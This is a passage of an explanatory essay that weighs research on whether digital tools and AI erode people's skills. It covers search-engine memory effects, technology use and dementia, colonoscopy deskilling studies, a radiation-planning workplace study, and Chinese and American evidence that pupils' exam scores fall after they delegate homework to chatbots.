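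Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and estimated a moderate overall effect. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes memory tests with measures of brain activity and of people's confidence in their own knowledge. Individual results ranged from −0.85 SD to an implausible 4.38 SD. The finding that people who know more are less susceptible to the effect does fit the calculator studies, in which prior knowledge also mattered.

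People remember less of what they expect to find again, much as a shopper with a list does not memorise it. These findings do not show that searching makes people worse at remembering in general.

### Technology use and ageing

If digital tools weakened general thinking, the damage might show in people who have used them for decades. Some researchers have predicted "digital dementia", in which a lifetime of technology use worsens cognitive abilities. Others have proposed "technological reserve", in which using technology helps preserve them.

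In *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), Benge and Scullin summarise their 2025 review, which combined 57 studies of 411,430 people aged 50 or older, with an average age of 69. The studies measured use of computers, smartphones and the internet, and those that tracked people over time did so for 6.2 years on average.

ScienceAlert reports that people who used the technology had a 58 percent lower risk of cognitive impairment, though strictly this figure refers to the odds, which are the number of impaired people for each unimpaired one. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports a hazard ratio of 0.74 (with a margin of 0.66 to 0.84) among people followed over time, which means that users were about 26 percent less likely to decline in any given period. None of the 57 studies found that technology raised the risk of dementia.

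These figures do not show that technology protects the brain. In Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults*, Benge himself stresses that "correlation is not causation". People in the early stages of decline may give up their computers because they find them confusing. Suppose, as an invented example, that technology has no effect on 1,000 older people, of whom 200 are impaired. If 70% of the healthy people use a computer but only half of the impaired people still do, about 15% of computer users are impaired, compared with 29% of non-users.

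| | Impaired | Healthy | Odds of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a computer | 100 | 560 | 0.18 |
| Does not | 100 | 240 | 0.42 |

The users' odds are 57 percent lower, almost exactly the real figure, even though using computers had no effect. Following people over time reduces this problem but does not remove it, because dementia develops for years before a doctor diagnoses it.

Wealth, education and health could also explain part of the association, since richer and healthier people are more likely both to own computers and to stay mentally sharp. The association remained when studies adjusted for these factors. But of 54 studies in Benge and Scullin's review, only 15 adjusted for socio-economic status and 22 for health, and the review could rule out these explanations only one at a time.

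Looking at people who change their habits helps a little. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* used an American survey that follows the same people over time. It found slower decline in orientation (knowing the date, for example) among those who took up online banking, shopping or social media, and faster loss of memory for events among those who stopped shopping online. Stopping may have sped up the memory loss, or failing memory may have led people to stop.

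A trial that teaches people to use the technology gives more direct evidence. Gong and Yang describe one by Slegers and colleagues, who taught internet skills to healthy older people with no internet experience and found no effect on their cognition, good or bad. Benge and Scullin's conclusion that technology "likely supports cognitive health" therefore goes further than their evidence. Their review is still good evidence against digital dementia, because a large harm would probably have shown up in at least some of the studies.

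It is weaker evidence about offloading. Scullin told Scientific American that this generation had used computers and phones for stimulating activities, such as puzzles and following the news, and for keeping in touch with friends. A grandmother who emails her family every day is probably thinking more than she would without a computer, whereas critics fear that chatbots will make people think less.

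### Whether AI is a different kind of tool

People who doubt that this reassuring record applies to AI usually point out that a chatbot can do the composing too. Pupils with calculators still had to decide which sum to do, whereas many now do their homework by pasting the whole question into a chatbot.

The evidence gives this argument some support, though old and new tools differ less sharply than the argument suggests. Satellite navigation stores a map but also decides where to turn, and the flight computers that pilots rely on do something similar. Pilots' navigation skills had also declined the most, and drivers' may be declining too. Calculators and saved files leave the decisions to the user, and people who rely on them seem to have lost very little beyond the ability to do the sums and remember the facts themselves. If this pattern holds, the loss of skill depends on how many decisions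 a tool takes over, and a chatbot can take over nearly all of them.

It also matters whether people learn a skill before they get a tool that can do it for them. Most pupils in the calculator studies had learned arithmetic first, and the older adults in Benge and Scullin's review had finished school long before they owned a smartphone. Both groups could lose a skill, but they had little risk of never learning it. Children who have a chatbot while they are learning to write and argue are like the fourth-graders, the only group for whom Hembree and Dessart found harm. The comparison is imperfect because a child can finish learning the times tables before using a calculator, but can't finish learning to reason before using a chatbot.

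Chatbots also differ from earlier tools in how far people can trust them. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can become part of its owner's mind if the owner always has it to hand and believes its contents without checking. Margondai and colleagues argue that a chatbot fails this test because its answers need checking. They cite research from 2024 in which language models expressed 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right. A pupil can check a calculator with a rough estimate, but checking a chatbot's argument requires reasoning about the subject, which the user may have stopped practising. As with autopilots, users also have less reason to look for errors when errors are rarer.

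On the other side, students copied from classmates, paid strangers for essays and found worked solutions online long before chatbots, so AI has mainly made it cheaper and easier to hand over reasoning and writing. A chatbot can also explain a step or set an exercise, which a pocket calculator could not. Schools adapted to calculators by teaching mental methods alongside them and keeping them out of some tests, and could do the same with AI.

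Few studies so far directly address the dispute. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers on harm from digital technology. Research on older technologies mostly described problems with attention and memory, while early work on AI pointed towards weaker critical thinking and creativity, as those who think AI is different would expect. But only 21 of the 584 papers with data were about AI, and most of these relied on self-reports. The review also covered only research on harm, so it cannot show how often AI use is harmless. Nearly all of the AI research studied adults and university students, leaving out young children, the group on which the calculator studies also provided the least evidence.

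## Doctors who search for polyps with AI

Colonoscopy is one of the few tasks in which researchers have measured experts' unaided skill both before and after AI arrived. The doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer, so doctors remove them.

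The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. The rate also depends on the patients, since men and older people have more adenomas.

The AI software analyses the video live and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one. Many boxes are false alarms. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, tracked the eyes of nine senior doctors during 42 colonoscopies with AI. False alarms appeared about 19 times per examination and drew the doctor's gaze about two times in three. The typical box vanished after a quarter of a second, but the doctor's attention usually stayed near that spot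 for about 1.1 seconds. That adds up to about 15 seconds of a seven-minute inspection.

The AI seems to be worth this distraction, at least in trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without. Results in ordinary practice are weaker. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no benefit and dropped it. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against the technology, because it is very uncertain whether finding the extra adenomas prevents cancers or deaths.

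### Fewer adenomas after AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on it switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

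In unaided examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The table converts the study's results into numbers per 1,000 examinations.

| Per 1,000 unaided examinations | Before AI | After AI | How often chance alone would produce such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 284 | 224 | 1 time in 100 |
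| Adenomas found | 540 | 430 | 7 times in 100 |
| Advanced adenomas found | 62 | 63 | 92 times in 100 |
| Patients with cancer found | 8 | 12 | 35 times in 100 |

If patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, doctors missed every adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before (margin of error 16 to 105). They found as many advanced adenomas (the ones closest to becoming cancer) as before, so they probably missed mostly small growths. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, explains that cancers and large polyps are much easier to see. The harm to patients is therefore uncertain, though some small adenomas grow.

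A commentary published with the study, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Whether that is accurate depends on what else changed in those months.

### Other explanations for the fall

The software switched on and off by date, so doctors did not choose which patients got the AI. If they had, the patients examined without it might have been unusual. But Zhou points out that it is unclear whether chance assigned every patient in the later group, and the earlier and later groups did differ. The later group had more men (45 percent against 38), which should have raised the detection rate, and was slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and age barely changed the result. However, the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest,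 and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

Poland also suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors with nearly twice the work may have been tired or rushed. Their workload may have grown less than that, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations and the doctors had stopped doing screening ones. A change in the kind of patient seems at least as likely to have affected the results. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the suspension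 may have confounded their comparison.

A comparison group of similar centres without AI would have faced the same suspension and the same winter, so a fall in their detection rate too would have pointed away from AI. The closest substitute is the doctors' record on AI days after the software arrived, when they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had AI. Since AI usually raises the rate in trials, this suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill had changed, such as the patients.

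Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently, suggesting that using AI weakened the doctors' unaided work and then offset only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors doing the unaided examinations in those trials were also using AI on other patients. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking the design of each trial. The 2.9-point gap in Poland between days with AI and days without it is also small enough to be due to chance, so it cannot settle the matter.

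The fall was uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest, and Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. This pattern could also be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who scores unusually well in one period has probably had some luck and will tend to score lower in the next. Regression to the mean cannot explain why the average fell, but it is a good reason to doubt that AI harms the best doctors most.

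### A lost skill or a lapse in attention

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suspected that they had changed their habits instead. The forgetting curve for cognitive skills, which shows most of the loss within three months, describes people who stop practising, as many pilots stopped navigating by radio beacon. These doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI, so a real loss of their ability to recognise an adenoma is unlikely.

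A lapse in attention could happen much faster. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. In another, on breast X-rays, readers detected fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. Both experiments fit the idea that people search less thoroughly when they expect a machine to search too. Neither shows that people keep doing so when they know the machine is off, which would have to be true for a lapse in attention to explain the Polish result.

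The journal later printed several letters about the study. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors with AI spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still work unaided. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They think doctors using AI wait for the boxes instead of searching systematically, and that trainees may never learn to search well.

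The Polish data don't show which of these explanations is right, because the researchers didn't record where doctors looked or how long they took to withdraw the camera. A hospital could learn more by telling its doctors that it will monitor their detection rates on days without AI. Monitoring should mostly fix a lapse in attention, but doctors who had lost skill would need retraining.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials to determine whether the effect is real. They agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the fall might have been larger if the study had counted sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also become cancer, because these take more mental effort to spot. They also agreed that the effect on less experienced doctors needs testing.

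### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

Two other studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) and 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined without AI. When working without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same.

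An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but noted that the study covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

In the Japanese data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI as in the rooms with it, and also more large adenomas, according to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. But cancers are hard to overlook, so the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed despite the matching.

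*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which the same 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
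|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of two, so the study could have missed a modest decline. The 5-millimetre limit also excludes the small growths that the Polish doctors probably missed.

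The studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had given up AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues, including Mori, who worked on both studies, therefore suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But hospitals that buy AI mostly intend to keep it, so the Polish arrangement is closer to what their doctors would face if the system suddenly failed.

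There is even less evidence from other branches of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, that directly tested whether doctors keep their skills after using AI.

### A year with an AI treatment planner

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 staff at a North American hospital system through their first year with AI that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The group included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

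Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans improved slightly. But after some months, staff began to worry about their own skills. "My intuition is rusting," said one senior doctor, who explained that he less often sensed immediately that a plan was wrong. The researchers also saw that a dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. This supports the first claim in the chain, that people do less hard thinking when a machine can do it for them.

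The evidence that their skills declined is weaker. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, it took longer than it used to, but this was an informal workshop exercise, and people used to a fast tool may feel slow without having lost any skill. The workshops also asked staff to draw their changing relationship with the AI and help design safeguards, which may have encouraged negative accounts. The staff may well be right, like the pilots who felt their hand-flying had worsened, but nobody measured their unaided skill before the AI arrived.

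Some of them found ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another had his team guess what plan the AI would make before they ran it, and gave a free coffee to whoever came closest. The guessing game takes little time and makes people think the case through before they see an answer.

Experienced staff tended to know when to distrust the software, and one ignored it for patients with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even in complex cases. Ehsan and colleagues expect skill to erode most among people who had not mastered manual planning before using the software.

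### Trainees who may never learn

In a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, Ke and colleagues similarly warn that heavy use of AI early in training could lead to never-skilling in clinical reasoning among medical students and junior doctors. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, describes three risks. Students may never learn to reason towards a diagnosis because the AI supplies it. They may not learn when to trust its output and when to check it. They may also lose the habit of monitoring their own reasoning and noticing when they are unsure.

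The education writer Barbara Oakley explains in *Never-Skilling* (2026) why supervisors might not notice gaps in trainees' skills. Trainees with AI can always look competent, and the gaps appear only when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

Ke and colleagues have no trial showing that this happens. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls their argument "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon". He adds that delegating work to AI may bypass the mental effort, while using it for explanations may support reasoning.

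The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors come closest to a test, but their results are hard to interpret. Their unaided detection did not fall, which counts against the worry. But about 17 months passed between their first phase and their last, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice. After adjustment for differences between patients, they had not clearly improved, so the AI may have held them back. It is equally possible that they had already stopped improving, since an earlier study cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees' detection rates levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and the Japanese study left out novices, so neither study can show what happens to a doctor who learns with AI from the first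 day. Finding that out would take a randomised trial with beginners.

Medical educators are proposing safeguards without waiting for such a trial. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions with the AI off, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record doctors' results with and without AI separately. A review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarised in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, gives supervisors a framework for overseeing trainees who use chatbots. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers both acquiring and keeping competence. While the society was still working on its guidelines, Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that the guidelines would rest on scarce evidence.

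## Chinese pupils who do their homework with AI

School pupils are beginners in most of what they study, so a chatbot that does their homework could stop them from ever acquiring a skill. Some of the best long-term evidence on this comes from China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, roughly ages 12 to 18, for 30 months. Almost none used AI at the start, and about 80 percent did by the end. Such evidence is rare. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, cites a Stanford review that found credible evidence of cause and effect in only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education.

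The pupils attended nine schools in one county in central China, where classes have 50 to 60 pupils and GDP per person is slightly below 6,000 dollars. In June 2025 their teachers sent them a questionnaire asking when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. Teachers told them to look up the date they registered with each app, and more than 96 percent gave valid answers. Most used Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Adoption sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when DeepSeek released new models.

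The local education bureau supplied the pupils' marks. The pupils sat monthly closed-book exams in every subject, which gave the researchers a long series of unaided tests. The pupils also did weekly homework on a digital platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment.

### How the comparison works

Pupils chose whether and when to use AI, so the researchers could not simply compare users with non-users. They instead used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. They rescaled all marks so that the average for pupils who had not started using AI is 100. The monthly exam results are below.

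| | Just before starting | Six to ten months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who started using AI | about 100 | about 80 | −20 |
| Pupils who never did | about 100 | about 100 | 0 |

The estimated effect is the users' change in score minus the other pupils' change, (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20. This subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally. If a harder later exam had lowered every pupil's score by 5 points, the users would have scored 75 and the others 95, and the estimate would still be −20.

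Pupils started in different months, so the researchers repeated this for each starting month. For pupils who started in month *g*, the effect in a later month *t* is

(their average change from month *g* − 1 to month *t*) − (the average change among never-users over the same months).

For pupils who started using AI in January 2025, for example, the researchers compared the change from December to June with the change among pupils who never used it over the same period. They then averaged the results for all the starting months.

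The method assumes that the two groups would have kept changing in step if nobody had used AI, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if the groups moved together beforehand. In the ten months before pupils started using AI, their exam marks followed the same path as the never-users' marks and differed by only about 0.2 percent.

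### Better homework and worse exams

Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their time on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their monthly exam scores had dropped by 20 percent. All three measures barely changed among pupils who never used AI.

The exam loss was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off. It may have grown partly because pupils needed time to learn how to get good homework answers from a general-purpose chatbot. In a randomised trial in Turkish high schools, where the chatbot already had the exercises, a 17 percent loss in maths appeared within one session. Another likely reason is that gaps build up as pupils do more of each course through AI.

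A fall of 20 points in these exams equals 1.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pupil to about the 8th percentile, or fourth or fifth from the bottom in a class of 55. By comparison, Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD for education programmes. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the Chinese effect extraordinarily large, comparing it with the 0.31 SD gain found in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

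The effect is large partly because the researchers averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages are less spread out than marks in one subject, because a pupil's good and bad subjects partly cancel out. The SD was about 15 points for the average but 26 for maths alone, so a fall of 22 points in maths is only 0.84 SD. This is the better figure to compare with other studies, since most of them test one subject.

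Even 0.84 SD is very large. Most education programmes add something modest to normal schooling, whereas a pupil who delegates homework gives up one of the main ways of practising. But Strömberg and colleagues estimate that users saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week out of 42 to 44 hours of study, or 5 to 6 percent. They offer several reasons why the loss could be so much greater than the lost study time would suggest. Answering questions teaches more per hour than most other kinds of study. Pupils who delegate weekend homework probably delegate weekday work too. Pupils who haven't worked through last week's material may also learn less from this week's lesson, and may lose cognitive endurance, the ability to sustain mental effort. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not measure any of them.

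### Entrance exams and the slow build-up

Chinese pupils take two exams that largely determine their future. The Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, sorts them into high schools, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, decides university admission. Few pupils neglect these exams, but some may not bother to study for their monthly exams.

The table shows how far users fell behind in June 2025, first on average and then for those who had started at least two years earlier.

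| Exam | All users | Users for two years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongkao (grade 9) | −7% | −24% |
| Monthly exam, grade 9 | −14% | −21% |
| Gaokao (grade 12) | −7% | −18% |
| Monthly exam, grade 12 | −11% | −14% |

The average loss on the entrance exams is small because most users had started recently and these exams cover several years of work. A grade 9 pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had studied five of the six terms of junior high school without it. If AI use lowers scores by about 24 percent on material from the terms when the pupil used it, this pupil would lose roughly 24 / 6 = 4 percent on the Zhongkao. A pupil with two years of use had at least four affected terms and would lose much more. Monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons, so the loss shows up there within months.

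Accounts of the study often leave out this distinction. Riley, for example, describes the 24 percent as a fall in pupils' overall performance on the high school entrance exam, but it applies only to the early starters.

Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short experiments underestimate the long-run harm from AI. They may be right, but their evidence for the two-year figures is weaker than their evidence on monthly exams. Each pupil took the exam behind the two-year figures only once, after most had started using AI, so the researchers had to use a monthly exam as the baseline and could not check whether the groups' scores had been following similar trends. The figures also depend on the few pupils who had started using AI by mid-2023. These pupils tended to be stronger, and stronger pupils lost more from AI than weaker ones. Some of the apparent effect of long use could therefore reflect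 which pupils started early.

The grade 12 pupils took the Zhongkao in 2022, before chatbots were widely available. Those who later used AI and those who never did scored almost the same on that exam, which is some reassurance that the two groups were similar to begin with.

### Pupils who delegated and pupils who kept working

Pupils who had never used AI generally took at least 50 minutes over an assignment. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81 percent took less than 50 minutes, and half took less than 45. These faster pupils got high homework marks, about what chatbots score on similar questions, but very low exam marks. They seem to have delegated the work to AI, although the researchers did not see what pupils typed into their apps.

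The remaining fifth spent about as long on homework as never-users. They got higher homework marks than never-users who spent the same time on it, which suggests that they did use AI, but their exam marks were similar. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, takes this to mean that they used AI to help with the work rather than do it for them, which would be explanatory use.

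The data can't show that pupils can use AI safely if they keep up their homework time. Pupils chose how long to spend after they had started using AI, and whatever led some to keep working may also have protected their exam marks. For example, a girl whose mother sits beside her while she does her homework will probably spend the full hour on it, but her mother may also make her revise for exams and stop her handing her weekday work to AI. Making another pupil spend an hour on homework with a chatbot open would not give him that supervision.

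Strömberg and colleagues make a similar point. If the pupils who kept working had closer supervision, supervising others might help them too. If they knew better how to learn with AI, the others would need to be taught that. The researchers think stronger motivation is a less likely explanation, because these pupils' exam marks were about average before they used AI. But motivated pupils can have average marks, so this does not rule out motivation. Randomly assigning some pupils to supervised homework sessions would be a better test.

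Heavier use went with larger losses. Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent on the monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30 percent. The loss also varied with the subject and the pupil:

| Group | Fall in monthly exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social science subjects | 27% |
| Science and maths | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
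| Lower secondary pupils | 24% |
| Upper secondary pupils | 17% |
| Boys | 22% |
| Girls | 18% |
| Top third on earlier exams | 24% |
| Bottom third on earlier exams | 16% |

Teachers told the researchers that older pupils had more supervised work and used AI with more restraint. Boys lost more than girls, mainly because they used AI for more hours, by their own account.

The larger loss among the strongest pupils is unexpected, since people who knew more were harmed less in the calculator and search-engine studies. Part of the difference arises because the falls are measured in points, on a scale where the average is 100. If everyone lost a fifth of their own score, a pupil on 112 would lose about 22 points and one on 88 about 18. That difference is roughly half the gap in losses between the top and bottom thirds. The strongest pupils may also have been getting more out of their homework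 before they gave it to AI.

### A penalty that shrank

The loss shrank during the study. Among pupils who had been using AI for exactly five months, it fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025. The loss also shrank among pupils who had all started in October 2022, so a change in the kind of pupil who was starting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Strömberg and colleagues think that pupils or teachers may have adapted to the technology, though they cannot show how.

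The pupils who started using AI in October 2022 later regained some of the ground they had lost on monthly exams, although they remained well behind pupils who never used it. This partial recovery is evidence against the strongest version of the "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegating weakens people and so leads them to delegate more. If that cycle ran unchecked, these pupils would have fallen further behind every year.

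The researchers estimate that AI lowered the average exam score of all pupils in the county, including those who didn't use it, by 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024 and by 9.9 percent in June 2025. The loss grew because many more pupils started using AI.

A decline of this size was still easy to miss. Each teacher usually sees a pupil's marks in one subject, where a fall of 20 percent over six months is not very rare even among pupils who don't use AI. Parents see all the marks, but they also see excellent homework. Before AI, pupils with better homework marks usually had better exam marks. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks tended to have lower exam marks.

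### Whether something else caused the fall

Pupils themselves reported when they started using AI, in some cases more than two and a half years later. If many had given a date that was too late, their exam marks would have begun to fall before the reported start, and they did not. If many had given a date that was too early, perhaps because they registered with an app and didn't use it for a while, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it really did, but its eventual size would be the same. Some pupils may also have hidden their AI use and been counted as never-users, which would make the loss look smaller than it was. This was probably uncommon, since hardly any never-users finished their homework unusually fast. Still, the marks change remarkably sharply at the reported dates, considering that teenagers supplied them from memory or an old registration, so log-in records from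 the apps would be a useful check.

By mid-2025 only about 5,000 pupils, a fifth of the total, had never used AI. They may have differed from users in ways that matter, such as having stricter parents, but their recorded characteristics were similar. Their earlier exam marks were within a point of the users' marks, and the largest difference was that 12.5 percent of them had parents in knowledge-intensive jobs, compared with 16.1 percent of users.

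The records put about half the families below 500 yuan (roughly 70 dollars) a month, which is hard to believe in a county where GDP per person is nearly 500 dollars a month. Similar recorded incomes are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were alike. The researchers also repeated the analysis after adding pupils who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group. The results match the originals to two decimal places, which is odd if the comparison group changed, so this check adds little. The groups' nearly identical exam marks in the ten months before pupils started using AI are much better evidence that they were alike.

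An event in a pupil's life might both lead them to start using AI and lower their marks. Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving to work in another part of China, after which their children often do much worse at school. A child left with grandparents might turn to a chatbot because nobody at home can help with the homework.

Strömberg and colleagues answer that the scores of pupils who did not use AI almost never fell by 20 percent within six months. Such upheavals must also have happened in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used AI, so if they explained the whole effect, large falls should have been common among non-users then. They could still explain part of it, as the World Bank points out, but probably only a small part. If, to take an invented example, one new user in ten had suffered an upheaval that lowered their score by 10 points, that would account for only 1 of the 20 points.

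Henkel objects that little is known about the quality of the exams. Teachers write and mark the monthly ones, and they might have made them easier as their classes did worse, which would hide some of the loss. The researchers therefore looked at exams that were the same across the county, and found a similar fall of about 23 percent. For the Zhongkao and Gaokao, a panel of experts writes the questions in a closed facility, and two markers grade each answer without knowing whose it is. Pupils who used AI did worse on these exams too, so poor exams are unlikely to explain the result.

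Henkel also objects, fairly, that the platform measures homework time only indirectly. A pupil can open an assignment and go to dinner, for example. But this would mainly affect the comparison between fast and slow workers, because the fall in exam marks does not depend on measured homework time.

Together, these checks make it likely that AI use caused most of the fall in marks. The exact size of the effect is less certain. The estimate comes from one county with large classes and a school system built around exams, so it may not apply to other countries.

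### A decade of maths problems in the United States

American data suggest the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses records from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill and used by more than four million students each year. The researchers did not know which students used AI, so they compared types of problem instead.

A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. The platform's graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot, because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were delegating their homework to AI, they should have sped up on word problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but not on graph problems. This is another difference-in-differences comparison, with graph problems as the comparison group instead of never-users.

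The researchers applied it to 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. Time on graph problems stayed stable, while older students spent less and less time on word problems.

| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% (could easily be chance) |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems compared with graph problems, so the later fall did not continue an old trend. The researchers suggest that older students delegate more because they do more of their work alone. In China the younger pupils lost more, but they were already in grades 7 to 9 and did their homework alone at weekends.

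The researchers also studied a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students sit it under supervision and others alone at home. On the unsupervised tests, time on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems, but it did not change on the supervised tests, so students had not simply become faster at word problems.

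The platform normally chooses questions to suit each student, so the researchers measured learning using only questions it had assigned at random. This left 6,698 answers from supervised tests. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60 percent of these problems right, they would now get about 53 percent. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of 44 percent to a fall of 2 percent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

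The researchers argue that only AI could explain why scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. The rise is strong evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but they would do that whatever had caused the supervised scores to fall. AI use during earlier study is a good candidate for the cause of that fall. So is anything else that makes word problems harder but not graph problems, such as weaker reading. Supervised students took no longer than before over word problems, which counts slightly against weaker reading, since weaker readers would probably be slower.

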